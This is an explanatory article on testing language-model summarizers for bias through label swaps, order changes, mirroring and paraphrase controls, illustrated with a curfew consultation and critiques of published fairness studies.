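# Symmetry and invariance tests for bias in AI summaries of people's values

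## Judging a summary's bias when there is no neutral summary to compare it with

Value summarization means condensing many people's statements of what they want or think right into a short text that others will act on. Staff at councils, government agencies and citizens' assemblies have long done this by hand. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can now do it for thousands of comments at once. An official who reads the summary instead of the comments relies on it to know who wants what, so a summarizer biased towards one side can bias the decision too. One way to look for this bias is a symmetry test, in which a tester changes something in the input that should make no difference, such as a speaker's name or the order of the comments, and checks whether the summary changes in a way it should not.

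Public consultations are an obvious use. Governments invite comments on proposed regulations, but agencies struggle to extract much from the huge volumes of often duplicate submissions (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026, *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*). Another use is online deliberation on platforms such as Pol.is, where participants post short opinions and software groups them as they arrive.

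*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind language model that used participants' opinions to write statements for groups to discuss, in search of common ground. In April and May 2023, 5,734 UK residents took part in its trial. They preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and their views converged more than in unmediated discussion. Support also rose more for majority positions than for minority ones, although the revised statements did mention minority critiques. The majority may have had better arguments, or the statements may have favored its positions, and we can't tell which from preference scores alone.

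### Why the neutral reference is missing

Testers usually grade a machine's summary by comparing it with a good one that a person wrote, or with the source text. To grade bias this way, they would need a neutral reference, a summary that people on every side accept as unbiased.

Some errors can be identified without a neutral summary. If six of ten residents favour a measure and the summary reports that most oppose it, the summary is false. Automatic scores can miss such errors. According to *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025), a debate summary that turns a speaker's opposition into support can still score highly on standard metrics if it preserves the rest of the content. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026), a study of diverging historical narratives, separates factual contradictions, such as casualty counts of 15,000 and 1,500, from interpretive disagreements, such as whether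 a war was justified. A summarizer should report the discrepancy between the two counts, because averaging them misrepresents both sources. But summarizing value statements also raises many questions that counting can't settle, such as how much room the smaller side deserves, whose reason comes first, and whether the issue is safety or freedom.

Researchers have written conflicting standards for how much room a summary should give different views. Suppose six of the ten residents give the same reason for the measure, while the other four each give a different reason against it.

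- The instructions for judging news summaries in *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) count "comparable space to different political viewpoints" as a mark of quality. Each side would get about half.
- Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, who apply the theory of voting to the control of AI, describe proportionality: a group that makes up x% of the stakeholders should be able to influence at least x% of the decisions. Carried over from decisions to words, that gives the six about 60%.
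- For product reviews, *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) counts distinct opinions. A summary that mentions 60% of the distinct negative points and 70% of the positive ones is fairer than one that mentions 80% and 50%. By this rule a summary could include all five reasons at equal length and spend four-fifths of its words on the minority.

All three are reasonable. A tester who picks one and measures distance from it has measured agreement with that choice.

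One approach is to ask readers to rate summaries for neutrality. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 opinions on ten public questions, had language models summarize them, and recruited another 4,500 people as raters. Each rater wrote their own opinion and then rated a summary from 1 to 5 on neutrality and three other scales. Language models were poor substitutes for these raters, since their scores never correlated above 0.4 with the human scores.

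Ratings of a summary's bias depend on the rater's own views. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers on 20 divisive issues. These were answers to political questions, not summaries of supplied statements, but the raters faced a similar task. On a scale from 0 to 1, approval averaged about 0.75 when the answer took the rater's side and below 0.5 when it took the other. Raters judged answers on their own side and answers with a paragraph for each side to be about equally fair, with agreement that the answer was fair averaging at most 2% lower for the balanced ones. Some raters objected to hearing the other side at all. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for balanced answers than for answers on their own side. Enríquez and colleagues report a similar pattern in experiments with flattering chatbots,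 where people saw a chatbot that agreed with them as unbiased and one that disagreed as biased, though the two were equally slanted in opposite directions.

Stray and colleagues define neutrality through approval. An answer qualifies if no other possible answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's, and the neutral answer is the qualifying one that the two sides approve of most equally. Their balanced answers came close to this, with average approval of 0.68 from the conservative side and 0.69 from the liberal side. On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. This is good evidence that opponents can accept the same text.

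It does not supply a neutral reference for value summarization, though. Each new topic would need its own survey. More seriously, a summary has to be faithful to particular statements, and approval does not measure faithfulness. Both sides might approve a summary that describes an even split when people actually divided six to four, and raters who see only the summary could not detect the error.

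### Four changes to the input

A symmetry test compares summaries from the same summarizer with each other, so the tester doesn't need to know what a neutral summary would contain. Suppose a town council asks residents about a night curfew for teenagers. A tester can alter the file of comments in four ways.

- A label swap replaces the name or group of a speaker or subject and leaves the rest of the text alone. A comment from "Emily, a nurse" becomes a comment from "Aisha, a nurse".
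- An order permutation presents the same comments in a different sequence, say latest first instead of earliest first.
- Mirroring exchanges the positions of the two sides, so that the majority view becomes the minority view or each claim becomes its counterpart. Six for the curfew and four against becomes six against and four for.
- A paraphrase test rewords the comments without changing their meaning. "Kids should be home by ten" becomes "Children ought to be indoors by ten o'clock".

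Counterfactual fairness has a causal definition, so changing a name in a text does not automatically test for it, even though label swaps look much like such a test.

### The symmetry gap

A language model picks its words partly at random, so one input can produce many different summaries. Write x for the input and S(x) for the distribution of summaries, meaning how likely the model is to produce each one. Write T for the change to the input and T′ for the matching change to the output. The symmetry gap is then

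gap = d( S(Tx), T′S(x) )

where d is some measure of distance between two distributions. To get S(Tx), the tester changes the comments first and then summarizes them. To get T′S(x), the tester summarizes the original comments and then makes the matching change in each summary. If the order of these two steps makes no difference, the gap is zero.

The notation comes from work on image recognition. In *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, Cohen and Welling (2016) call a network Φ equivariant when Φ(Tx) = T′Φ(x). For example, shifting a photograph and then passing it through the network gives the same result as passing the original through and then shifting the output. Invariance is the special case in which T′ does nothing, so applying T to the input leaves the output unchanged.

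Summaries should be invariant under order permutation and paraphrase. The council should get the same summary in substance whichever comment came first and however the residents phrased their views, except that any comment numbers it cites should change to match the new order. Under mirroring, summaries should be equivariant, so if the majority has changed sides, the summary should report that it has. Label swaps can require invariance or equivariance, depending on whether the summary names speakers. A summary that names none should stay the same, but one that credited a point to Emily should now credit it to Aisha and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged.

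A summarizer should be equivariant under mirroring, because an invariant one would be useless. It would write the same text whether six residents or four favoured the curfew, so the council could not learn from it which view prevailed. Cohen and Welling similarly argue that a network processing images cannot determine from invariant features alone whether those features are in the right arrangement.

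Symmetry tests are harder to apply to text than to images. Unlike a ten-pixel shift, a paraphrase has no exact reverse, and two people will reword the same comment differently. T′ is also hard to apply to whole sentences, because no mechanical rule can mirror "residents worry about crime near the station". A practical workaround is to pick a feature that can be counted or scored, such as each side's share of the words, and compare averages over many runs.

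That shortcut can miss changes in how the summarizer behaves. Suppose the majority gets 70% of the words in every run before the change, but afterward gets 100% in half the runs and 40% in the other half. The average is the same, but a council normally reads only one summary, and that summary could now be very different. The tone could also shift without changing the word share. Even without a real change, two batches of summaries from the same input will differ a little by chance, so the tester can't interpret a small gap without knowing how much batches normally vary.

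### The curfew example

Ten residents comment on the curfew. Six favour it and four oppose it, in comments of similar length and detail. Averaged over many runs, the six supporters get 70% of the summary's words. The tester then mirrors the file, so that six residents oppose the curfew and four favour it, and the six opponents get 55% of the words.

| | Words for the curfew's supporters | Words for its opponents |
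|---|---|---|
| Original file, S(x): six favour, four oppose | 70% | 30% |
| What symmetry requires after mirroring, T′S(x) | 30% | 70% |
| What the summarizer produces after mirroring, S(Tx) | 45% | 55% |

The symmetry gap is 15 percentage points in favour of the curfew. As the majority, supporters get 70% and opponents get 55%. As the minority, supporters get 45% and opponents get 30%. A majority of six therefore gets 62.5% on average, plus 7.5 points if it supports the curfew or minus 7.5 if it opposes it.

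The tester has found this tilt without deciding what the majority ought to get. A summarizer that gave the six 60% in both files would have no gap. Neither would one that gave them 50% in both, or 90%. The three standards for news, voting and reviews would rank these summarizers differently, and mirroring cannot choose between them. (An even split is the exception, because a summarizer that also ignores names and order must then give each side half on average.)

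The six opponents' comments in the mirrored file need to match the six original supporters' comments in length and detail. If they were shorter or vaguer, some of the 15 points could come from the comments and not from the summarizer. A label swap changes only a word or two, but mirroring may require new comments, and whoever writes them can introduce a slant.

### Anonymity and neutrality in voting theory

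Voting theorists worked out the same idea decades earlier for something simpler, a rule that turns votes into a result. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, studied choices between two options. Hansen (2009), in slides of the same title, gives May's conditions as formulas. Each voter i has a value Dᵢ, which is 1 for a vote for the first option, −1 for the second and 0 for indifference. The rule f turns the list of values into a group result of 1, −1 or 0, where 0 is a tie.

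Anonymity, which May called the egalitarian condition, holds if shuffling the voters never changes the result: f(D₁, …, Dₙ) = f(D₍ⱼ₍₁₎₎, …, D₍ⱼ₍ₙ₎₎) for every permutation j. A rule that counts one person's vote twice violates this condition. *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* describes anonymity as requiring the ranking to be "independent of voters' labels" and links it to the political theorist Robert Dahl's principle of voting equality among citizens.

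A voting rule is neutral if reversing every vote reverses the result: f(−D₁, …, −Dₙ) = −f(D₁, …, Dₙ). Suppose a curfew needs more than two-thirds of the votes to pass. It fails with six votes in favour and four against, and it still fails when every vote is reversed, so the rule is not neutral.

Anonymity is thus a form of invariance and neutrality a form of equivariance, with the minus sign corresponding to T′. The parallel extends to rules that return a probability for each option, for which Brandt and Lederer (2024) define both conditions in *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*. Anonymity means that the probabilities stay the same when voters swap preferences, and neutrality means that when two options trade places in every voter's preferences, their probabilities trade places too, much as S(Tx) should equal T′S(x).

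May proved that simple majority decision is the only rule for choosing between two options that satisfies anonymity, neutrality and two further conditions. The rule must always give a definite result, and if the vote is tied or already favours an option, one voter's move towards that option must make it the winner. Anonymity and neutrality alone are not enough to single out majority rule, because a rule that declares a tie unless everyone agrees also satisfies both. That rule would call a six-to-four vote a tie, while majority rule would pick a winner. Kenneth Arrow observed, in a passage that Hansen quotes, that with more than two options more than one rule satisfies all four conditions, including plurality voting and adding up ranks.

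Bachmann and colleagues doubt that anonymity suits every case of collective control of AI. A system can satisfy it by ignoring everybody, since it then treats everyone equally. Similarly, a model that summarizes every consultation as "residents expressed a range of views" passes all four symmetry tests with a gap of zero, but the council learns nothing from it. May's condition on the voter who changes sides rules out the equivalent voting rule, which always declares a tie, but the symmetry tests include no such condition.

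Their other doubt is that people whom a system affects more may deserve more consideration, which anonymity forbids. If the four opponents of the curfew are the teenagers it would keep indoors, a council could reasonably want their objections to carry extra weight in the summary. A label swap that changes a speaker's age from seventeen to seventy would then produce a gap that the council wants. Somebody has to decide whether the speaker's age should matter before running the test.

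## Rewording the input, and how much summaries vary by chance

A summary of the curfew comments varies by chance from run to run, and it may also shift when someone changes "kids" to "children" in one comment. The noise floor is how much summaries differ when the input is unchanged or harmlessly reworded. A tester who swaps a name has to compare the resulting change with this floor before concluding that the name caused it.

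The best evidence on this comes from medical questions with fixed answers, not from summaries. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave language models 919 multiple-choice cases in which the patient's gender had no bearing on the diagnosis. Swapping all the gendered words ("he" for "she", "male" for "female") changed 14.9% of one model's answers, while rewording one sentence of each case and leaving the gender alone changed 14.1%. A difference that small could easily be chance (p = 0.27), so the 14.9% figure is not by itself good evidence of gender bias.

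That model was fairly small, with 8 billion parameters. A 70-billion-parameter model changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the rewording, a difference less easily explained by chance (p = 0.038). So the larger model seemed to react to gender, but only by about 1.4 percentage points. Any edit of the same size would probably have produced most of the 7.4%.

### Why an edit never changes only one thing

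A tester can change a patient's gender only by changing words, for example by replacing the pronouns, adding a line with the patient's gender, or changing the first name. Each of these edits also changes things unrelated to gender, such as how common the words are and how the sentence reads. Yang and colleagues call such an edit a compound treatment, a term from causal inference. If two ways of writing "this patient is a woman" lead to different answers, the effect of gender has no single value.

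They therefore estimate how much the incidental part contributes. They first calculate what fraction of the tokens (the word pieces that a model reads) the swap changed. Then they have another model reword the original text without changing its meaning, altering the same fraction of tokens to within half a percentage point. The rewording model gets up to 50 attempts, and if none is close enough, they keep the closest one that doesn't exceed the target fraction. In one case the gender swap changed 1 token out of 58, and the matching paraphrase changed "somewhat intense ache" to "fairly intense ache".

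Matching the size of the edits matters because larger edits change more answers, so a one-word swap would look harmless if it were compared with a heavy rewrite. On one question, rewording 5% of the tokens changed 6% of a model's answers, and rewording 60% changed 14%.

The test then uses each case as its own control. For case i, with d as a distance between two outputs,

Δᵢ = d(original, swapped) − d(original, paraphrased)

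If the swap has no effect beyond that of rewording, Δ should average zero or less. A paired t-test checks whether the average is further above zero than chance would explain. Some borderline cases change with any edit, and subtracting within each case keeps those changes from being attributed to the swap.

Yang and colleagues applied this to an earlier study, which had concluded that gender and writing style influence models more than they influence human experts. They used 100 patient descriptions, each with three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient could manage at home. They edited the descriptions in four ways: swapping the gender, removing it, adding hedges like "maybe", and adding colourful language like "really". With two models and five measures of change, there were 120 tests, of which 5 were significant. All five came from adding colourful language on the smaller model,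 so neither gender edit had a significant effect.

With only 100 descriptions, the tests could have missed a small gender effect. Paraphrases that accidentally change the meaning also make a gender effect harder to detect, because they increase the variation it has to exceed. Yang and colleagues therefore interpret their null results as "indistinguishable from rewording", not as proof of no effect. The method does detect large effects. When they swapped the gender and asked "Is this patient male?", the smaller model changed 87% of its answers.

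### Size and direction

One gender bias clearly remained after controlling for the effect of paraphrasing. Yang and colleagues asked two models whether the subjects of 4,472 biographies were professors or nurses. Rewriting a biography to be about a woman lowered the odds of "professor" by about 40%. But swapping the gender changed under 1% more answers than paraphrasing did, because the models were usually so confident that a shift of this size didn't change the answer.

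The 40% is a signed effect, so it includes the direction of each change in the output. The share of changed answers is unsigned because it counts changes regardless of direction. Random variation changes outputs in both directions, so it mostly cancels out in a signed average but accumulates in an unsigned one.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, had five models rate the urgency of 9,346 emergency cases, each in a male and a female version. Nemotron-3-Super changed 43.8% of its ratings when the patient's gender was swapped, but men and women received the less urgent rating about equally often. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed only 12.0%, but when its ratings differed, the woman received the less urgent one 2.15 times as often as the man. Nemotron therefore does much worse when changes are counted regardless of direction, though DeepSeek is the one that puts women at a disadvantage.

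Young and Matthews estimated the floor without a paraphrase control. They ran 500 cases twice through a third model, Gemini-3-Flash, which changed 0.4% of its ratings. This floor seems far too low for DeepSeek and Nemotron. In another condition, Young and Matthews removed the name, age and gender, which should have made the two versions of each case identical. DeepSeek still changed 11.9% of its ratings, almost exactly as many as with gender included, but now evenly in both directions. So gender seems to have had little effect on how often DeepSeek changed a rating but a large effect on the direction of the change. Nemotron changed 63.5%, more than the 43.8% it changed with gender included, so the 43.8% is not evidence that it is sensitive to gender.

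This also limits one of Yang and colleagues' null results. They re-examined 70 decisions about people of different ages, races and genders, and found that none of 14 demographic contrasts exceeded the paraphrase control. Describing the person as Black instead of white had raised the larger model's log-odds of a favourable "yes" by 1.00 on average, a sizeable shift. But the tests were unsigned, so they could have missed a consistent shift in one direction.

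For value summaries, the direction of the changes usually matters most. A council can accept a summary that varies a little after a name change, but not one that repeatedly takes space from the same side and gives it to the other.

### Random words as a control

*When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compares targeted swaps with random ones. Basu and Chakraborty wrote short cases in ten fields, including hiring, lending and finance, and had 11 models choose between fixed decisions. They changed names and other demographic details, the prestige of a source (a JP Morgan analyst became a retail investor's blog), or the framing ("95% survived" became "5% died"). Their method also calls for 20 versions of each case with random word substitutions, equal in length to the targeted swap and in the same part of the text. A case counts as a win if the targeted swap changes the decision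 and the random substitutions change it less often on average. They take a win rate above 55% as confirmation that the swap itself matters.

They report no win rates, so whether their effects exceed this control is unknown. The threshold also looks unworkable. A case can only be a win if the targeted swap changed the decision, so the win rate cannot exceed the share of decisions changed, which was at most 22.6% in any field. Random words are also a harsher control than paraphrases, because they can change or destroy the meaning, which gives a model good reason to decide differently.

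Basu and Chakraborty also report a milder control, in which about 5% of decisions changed across 300 pairs of cases that differed only in punctuation or one synonym. Demographic swaps changed 2.2% of decisions on average and less than 5% in each of the ten fields. Prestige changes averaged 5.8% and framing changes 5.0%, both close to the control. Only three results have a confidence interval wholly above 5%: prestige in finance (22.6%), framing in finance (20.4%) and prestige in hiring (10.9%). The prestige effect in finance may be partly reasonable, since a professional analyst's rating could be better evidence than a blog's.

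A single floor for all 11 models is also crude. Across all three kinds of swap, the models changed between 1.1% and 7.7% of their decisions. A steady model might have a floor of 1%, and a real 4% effect of names in that model would then be mistaken for noise under the shared floor.

### Measuring change in free text

When a model chooses from fixed answers, a tester can compare the probability of "yes" before and after an edit to the input. Yang and colleagues' most sensitive measures work this way, but Yang and colleagues warn that such measures are meaningless for open-ended text. Summaries have no fixed options, so the tester has to generate many from each version of the input and choose how to measure the distance between them.

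Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, turn this into a formal test. They sample equal numbers of answers to the original and changed prompts, then measure how similar the original answers are to each other and to the answers from the changed prompt. If the change had no effect, the two sets of similarities should look alike. To see how much these sets would differ by chance alone, they repeatedly shuffle all the answers into two random groups and redo the calculation. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the observed one.

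GPT-4's answers to a health question changed detectably when it was told to act as a comedian, but not when it was told to act in any of four medical roles.

This procedure compares an edit's effect with the variation between repeated samples from an unchanged input, which is smaller than the variation between paraphrases. Yang and colleagues made both comparisons on the 100 patient descriptions. The edit's effect exceeded the variation from repeated sampling in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but in 12 of those 14 it did not exceed the variation from paraphrasing. The two tests used different statistics, which may explain part of the drop. With enough samples, even replacing "kids" with "children" will probably give a significant difference. A tester should therefore run paraphrases through the same procedure and compare effect sizes as well as p-values.

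The result also depends on how the distance between summaries is measured. Word-overlap scores such as BLEU and ROUGE count shared words and phrases. Rauba and colleagues point out that "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" give the same advice in different words, so overlap overstates the difference. Overlap can also understate a difference. "Six residents support the curfew and four oppose it" and "Four residents support the curfew and six oppose it" use the same words but report opposite majorities.

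Counts of mentions are easier to interpret. The tester counts the words given to each side, or checks whether each reason appears. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses a similar measure for chatbot replies. A classifier answers a yes-or-no question about each reply, and the effect of an edit is the change in the rate of "yes". Many such effects are fragile. In one set drawn from real conversations, 1,294 of 4,433 claims about edits remained after filtering, which included checks for reproducibility and confounding. Counts are useful in a test for bias because they show the direction of a change, but they don't capture tone or anything else the tester didn't think to count.

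Embedding similarity is less affected by rewording. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. But so do texts on the same topic, so a summary that reverses who supports the curfew may barely lower the similarity score. The result also depends on the embedding model. When Rauba and colleagues told a model to act as a doctor, one embedding model showed no significant change in the answers, while three others showed a highly significant one.

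Another language model can act as a judge and score qualities that counting misses, such as whether a summary treats the opponents as reasonable. But a judge's scores also vary by chance, model judges can disagree with each other, and in the deliberation experiment with 4,500 raters their scores matched people's poorly. The swapped name itself might also affect a judge's score. If the summaries mention "Emily" or "Aisha", the tester should mask the names before scoring, or any bias in the judge will look like bias in the summarizer.

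### A name swap read against two floors

Suppose a tester replaces the names of the six residents who favour the curfew and measures what share of the summary's words their side gets, averaged over 50 summaries. This share has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between single summaries, so the difference between two batches of 50 has a standard error of 10 × √(2/50) = 2 points. The tester also makes ten paraphrased files, each changing as many tokens as the name swap did.

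| Change to the file | Change in the supporters' share of words (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None, second batch of 50 | Usually between −4 and +4 |
| Ten length-matched paraphrases | −7, −5, −4, −2, −1, +1, +2, +4, +5, +7 |
| Name swap | −6 |

The swap changed the share by 6 points, more than repeated sampling would normally produce. But two of the ten paraphrases changed it by 7 points, so a change of this size is not unusual for an edit of this length.

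One file is not enough evidence, so the tester repeats the exercise on 40 consultations, with one swap and one paraphrase for each. Suppose the swaps change the supporters' share by −3 points on average and the paraphrases by 0, both with a standard deviation of 4.6 points. If the changes follow a bell curve, their average size, ignoring direction, is about 4.4 points for swaps and 3.7 for paraphrases. That difference of 0.7 is about as large as its standard error, so the tester can't detect an effect by comparing sizes alone. The signed difference is 3 points with a standard error of about 1. That is hard to attribute to chance, and it shows that the new names reduce the space given to supporters.

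### When the control hides a bias

Paraphrasing has two uses, and they can conflict. As a control, it shows how much any small edit changes a summary, so that the tester can discount the effects of label swaps accordingly. It is also a test for bias, since residents should not lose influence over a summary because of how they write. A tester who treats all effects of rewording as noise assumes that summaries have no bias based on writing style.

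Rewording may affect some groups more than others. Zhong, Teku and Tandon (2025), in *Prompt Fairness*, had a language model reword questions as if people of different races and genders were asking them. A second model then predicted from census-style data whether a person had a high income. They scored how much its predictions varied across rewordings within each group, with 0 meaning no variation. The score was 0.28 for the Black women's versions, 0.11 for white men's, 0.09 for Black men's and 0.04 for white women's. Accuracy was also lowest for the Black women's versions, at 60% against 70% to 75% for the others. Both models were small and the styles were a model's imitation of how these groups write, so the results are weak evidence about real people. They still show that sensitivity to rewording can be uneven. Arora, Karimi and Flek (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of LLMs to Paraphrasing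 Based on Sociodemographic Factors*, similarly found that rewording questions in styles linked to age and gender significantly affected models' performance.

Suppose that half of a council's comments come from long-term residents and half from recent arrivals. Harmless rewording lowers the share of summaries that include a long-term resident's reason by 1 percentage point and the share that include a recent arrival's reason by 9 points, an average of 5. The tester then labels the long-term residents' comments as coming from recent arrivals, and the share of summaries that include their reasons falls by 5 points. The tester subtracts the average effect of rewording, gets zero, and reports no bias.

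That report misses two things. For the comments that the tester relabelled, the right floor was 1 point, so about 4 points of their loss came from the label itself. Yang and colleagues' paired test would detect this, since it compares each comment with a paraphrase of that same comment. It would not detect the other problem, which is that recent arrivals lose 9 points when their comments are reworded and long-term residents lose only 1, because it subtracts those 9 points as well. To detect that gap, the tester has to report the floor separately for each group and treat a difference between floors as a finding.

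Different kinds of rewording should also be tested separately. *Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on questions about social bias and general knowledge, using five kinds of paraphrase: changed prepositions, synonyms, active and passive voice, formal style, and African American English. The effects differed by kind, and testing each kind separately revealed weaknesses that unrestricted paraphrasing hid. Changing prepositions is a reasonable control for a name swap, but rewriting a comment in a dialect is a poor one, because a model can infer a writer's identity from style, and any bias against speakers of that dialect would become part of the noise floor.

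The paraphrases need checking. Chataigner and colleagues had people review 4,452 paraphrases written by language models, and the quality was inconsistent. Reviewers agreed with 93% of the paraphrases that the automatic filter accepted for formal style, but only 43% of those it accepted for changes between active and passive voice. A council's tester would do better to have people reword a sample of comments by hand, and to ask some of the original commenters whether the new version keeps their meaning.

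## Changing who is said to have spoken, or who is spoken about

A label swap can change a comment's speaker, for example from Emily to Aisha, or its subject, for example by renaming a police sergeant the comment complains about. Researchers have tested summarizers with both kinds of swap, but only the tests of speaker swaps used text close to value statements.

Those statements were comments on proposed US regulations. Courts can strike down a rule if the agency ignored significant comments, and some agencies already use AI to process them. The Department of Justice's Docketscope, for example, detects duplicate comments, groups them by topic and picks out substantive arguments. *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others* (Kim, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models summarize the same comment differently depending on who signs it.

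### One comment with 32 signatures

Kim and colleagues took 182 comments from two consultations held in 2025. Of these, 102 were about the Interior Department's rules for environmental reviews and 80 were about repealing limits on greenhouse gas emissions. Most of the writers (143) opposed the proposal they were commenting on. Kim and colleagues removed whatever identified the writer, such as names, jobs, family roles and places. Then they added an opening line like "My name is Mary Miller, and I am a street vendor" and signed the comment with the same name.

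There were 16 names, two for each combination of gender and four racial groups (white, Black, Hispanic and Asian). Each name appeared once as a financial analyst and once as a street vendor, making 32 versions, and a 33rd had no name or job. The two jobs score 67 and 22 for occupational prestige, on a scale that in practice runs from about 15 to 89, and neither suggests expertise in environmental rules. A pilot used a PhD instead, but a reader might have good reason to give a PhD's argument more credit.

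Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, summarized every version with the instruction "Summarize this public comment". They produced 46,528 summaries of labelled comments. Each summary covered a single comment, so the experiment tests only one step of value summarization and does not show what happens when many comments must fit into one summary.

Kim and colleagues scored each summary on four measures and subtracted the score of the summary without a label:

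Δ(label) = score(summary with label) − score(summary without label)

Comparing two labels cancels out the unlabelled summary's score, so the difference between the vendor's Δ and the analyst's Δ is the difference between their scores.

| Measure | Average score | Street vendor minus financial analyst | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the original comment (embeddings) | 0.77 | −0.010 | −0.011 to −0.009 |
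| Sentiment, from −1 to 1 | −0.25 | +0.028 | +0.015 to +0.041 |
| Length, as a fraction of the comment's length | 0.55 | −0.003 | −0.005 to −0.001 |
| Reading level, in US school grades | 18.3 | −0.71 | −0.80 to −0.61 |

Summaries of comments attributed to the street vendor were slightly less similar to the comments, slightly more positive and easier to read. The difference in length was less than one word for a 200-word comment.

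The differences in similarity and reading level are unlikely to be due to chance. Kim and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and corrected for the number of tests. They also ran 20 of the comments through every model five times, and the scores for three of the measures were stable, with reliabilities of 0.83 to 0.89. The reliability for sentiment was 0.695, just under their threshold of 0.70. The differences in similarity and reading level appeared in both consultations and, for 25 of the comments, with two other prompts. The sentiment difference disappeared with one of those prompts, and the length difference disappeared with both.

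Kim and colleagues did not include a paraphrase control for the label itself. In their closest test, they added about two spelling and grammar mistakes per 100 words to 94 of the less well-written comments. This hardly changed the average scores, but it doesn't show how much they would change if a tester replaced one job with another of equal prestige.

All eight models had a similarity gap in the same direction. The gap averaged about 0.009 for Google's models and 0.013 for Anthropic's. Kim and colleagues argue that an agency choosing a model is therefore choosing a level of fairness, which the government's security certification for cloud services doesn't check.

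A gap in scores between two speaker labels doesn't show whether one label lowers scores or the other raises them. For Anthropic's models, a calculation from the published averages suggests that the vendor's summaries scored about as well as unlabelled ones, and the analyst's about 0.01 better.

### The job title inside the summary

Summaries often mention who wrote the comment. Google's Gemini 3 Flash described one unlabelled comment as "written from an Evangelical Christian perspective". When the same comment had a label, the summary began "Blanca Rodriguez, an Evangelical Christian and street vendor". Kim and colleagues describe no step that removes names and jobs from the summaries before scoring. If they stayed in, two otherwise identical summaries would get different scores.

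The tester could avoid this problem by applying T′, which means replacing "financial analyst" with "street vendor" in the analyst's summary before comparing it with the vendor's.

Reading level shows how much this could matter. The measure is the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which depends only on the length of sentences and words:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

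"Financial analyst" has six syllables and "street vendor" has three. In a 50-word summary that mentions the job once, replacing the first title with the second lowers the grade by 11.8 × 3/50 = 0.71, which is the entire effect in the table. In a 100-word summary, the effect would be half as large.

The other results also fit this explanation, though less neatly. Both titles are two words long, so which title is used can't affect length, and length is where the jobs differed least. The title could easily affect similarity, since "financial analyst" is probably closer in meaning to a text about regulation than "street vendor" is. Adding any name and job lowered similarity by 0.037 on average, and by 0.080 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the gap between the two jobs was 0.010. The differences between providers might partly reflect how often each model repeats the title.

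In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues also found that the gap between the jobs was widest for badly written comments. They suggest that low status and weak writing might compound each other. But length might also explain the result, because a job title takes up more of a short summary and weak comments tend to be short. Of the 86 comments they classed as non-substantive, 78 were short.

The job effect may not come only from the title. It could be real, and the models may have learned to associate professional status with credibility, as Kim and colleagues suggest. Replacing both titles in the existing summaries with the same placeholder and scoring them again would largely settle the question and take little work.

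Their most extreme example is also weaker evidence than it first appears. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarized one text in detail when it had no label, but when the text was introduced as coming from "Mary Miller, a street vendor", the model's summary was that she had provided no substantive feedback. The text appears to be a page from the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and the unlabelled summary named the Environmental Protection Agency as the text's author. A street vendor's introduction above an official notice is some reason to conclude that her own comment is missing. Kim and colleagues also compare this summary with the unlabelled one, not with the analyst's, so the example doesn't show that her job made the difference.

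### Sixteen names but only two jobs

Kim and colleagues conclude that race had no consistent effect and gender had none. Race made a statistically significant difference to sentiment and length, but not to similarity or reading level. They attribute the differences to particular names, because names from the same group gave different results. In their published coefficients, switching between "Darnell Washington" and "Jermaine Jefferson", both used as names for Black men, changed similarity by 0.030, three times the gap between the two jobs. A model might associate "Washington" with the city or the first president, for example.

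The same doubt applies to occupation, and here the experiment can't resolve it. It used only one job at each level of prestige, so the models may have reacted either to low status or to the words "street vendor". A better design would use several jobs at each level. The differences between jobs of similar prestige would then serve as a floor.

One of Kim and colleagues' robustness checks would have given the same result whatever the models did. They report that the occupation effect changed by 0% when they accounted for each name separately, and take this to mean that the effect was identical for every name. But each name appeared equally often with both jobs, so average differences between names cancel out of the comparison. In fact, another exploratory test found that the job gap in similarity varied between racial groups.

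The evidence that race and gender don't matter is not very strong either. Among white names, the estimated effect of a woman's name on similarity was −0.006, with a 95% interval from −0.025 to +0.012. That range includes effects more than twice the size of the occupation effect. For Asian names the estimate was −0.016, which is larger than the occupation effect, but the interval ran from −0.034 to +0.003. The intervals are wide because there were only 16 names, and producing more summaries with the same names would not narrow them much.

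Kim and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit with and without an effect, and these strongly favour no effect of race or gender. But their formula penalizes each extra effect according to the sample size, which they count as the 46,528 summaries. For a question about names, this makes the evidence for no effect look much stronger than it is.

Averaging over models can also hide opposite effects. The pilot used only four comments but about 25 names per group, and measured how much each summary differed from the unlabelled one. Black names changed one Llama model's summaries more than white names did, but changed Claude 3 Haiku's summaries less.

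Kim and colleagues list other limits. Embedding similarity can't show whether a summary keeps the original argument, and no people judged the summaries. They tested commercial versions of the models with a minimal instruction, and don't know how officials use such tools. They left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, because the randomness setting on those models can't be set to zero.

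For a council, the largest gap in the evidence is probably that it covers only one comment at a time. When a model condenses a thousand comments into a page, a small loss of detail might make no difference, or it might determine which reasons get left out.

### Comparing real groups

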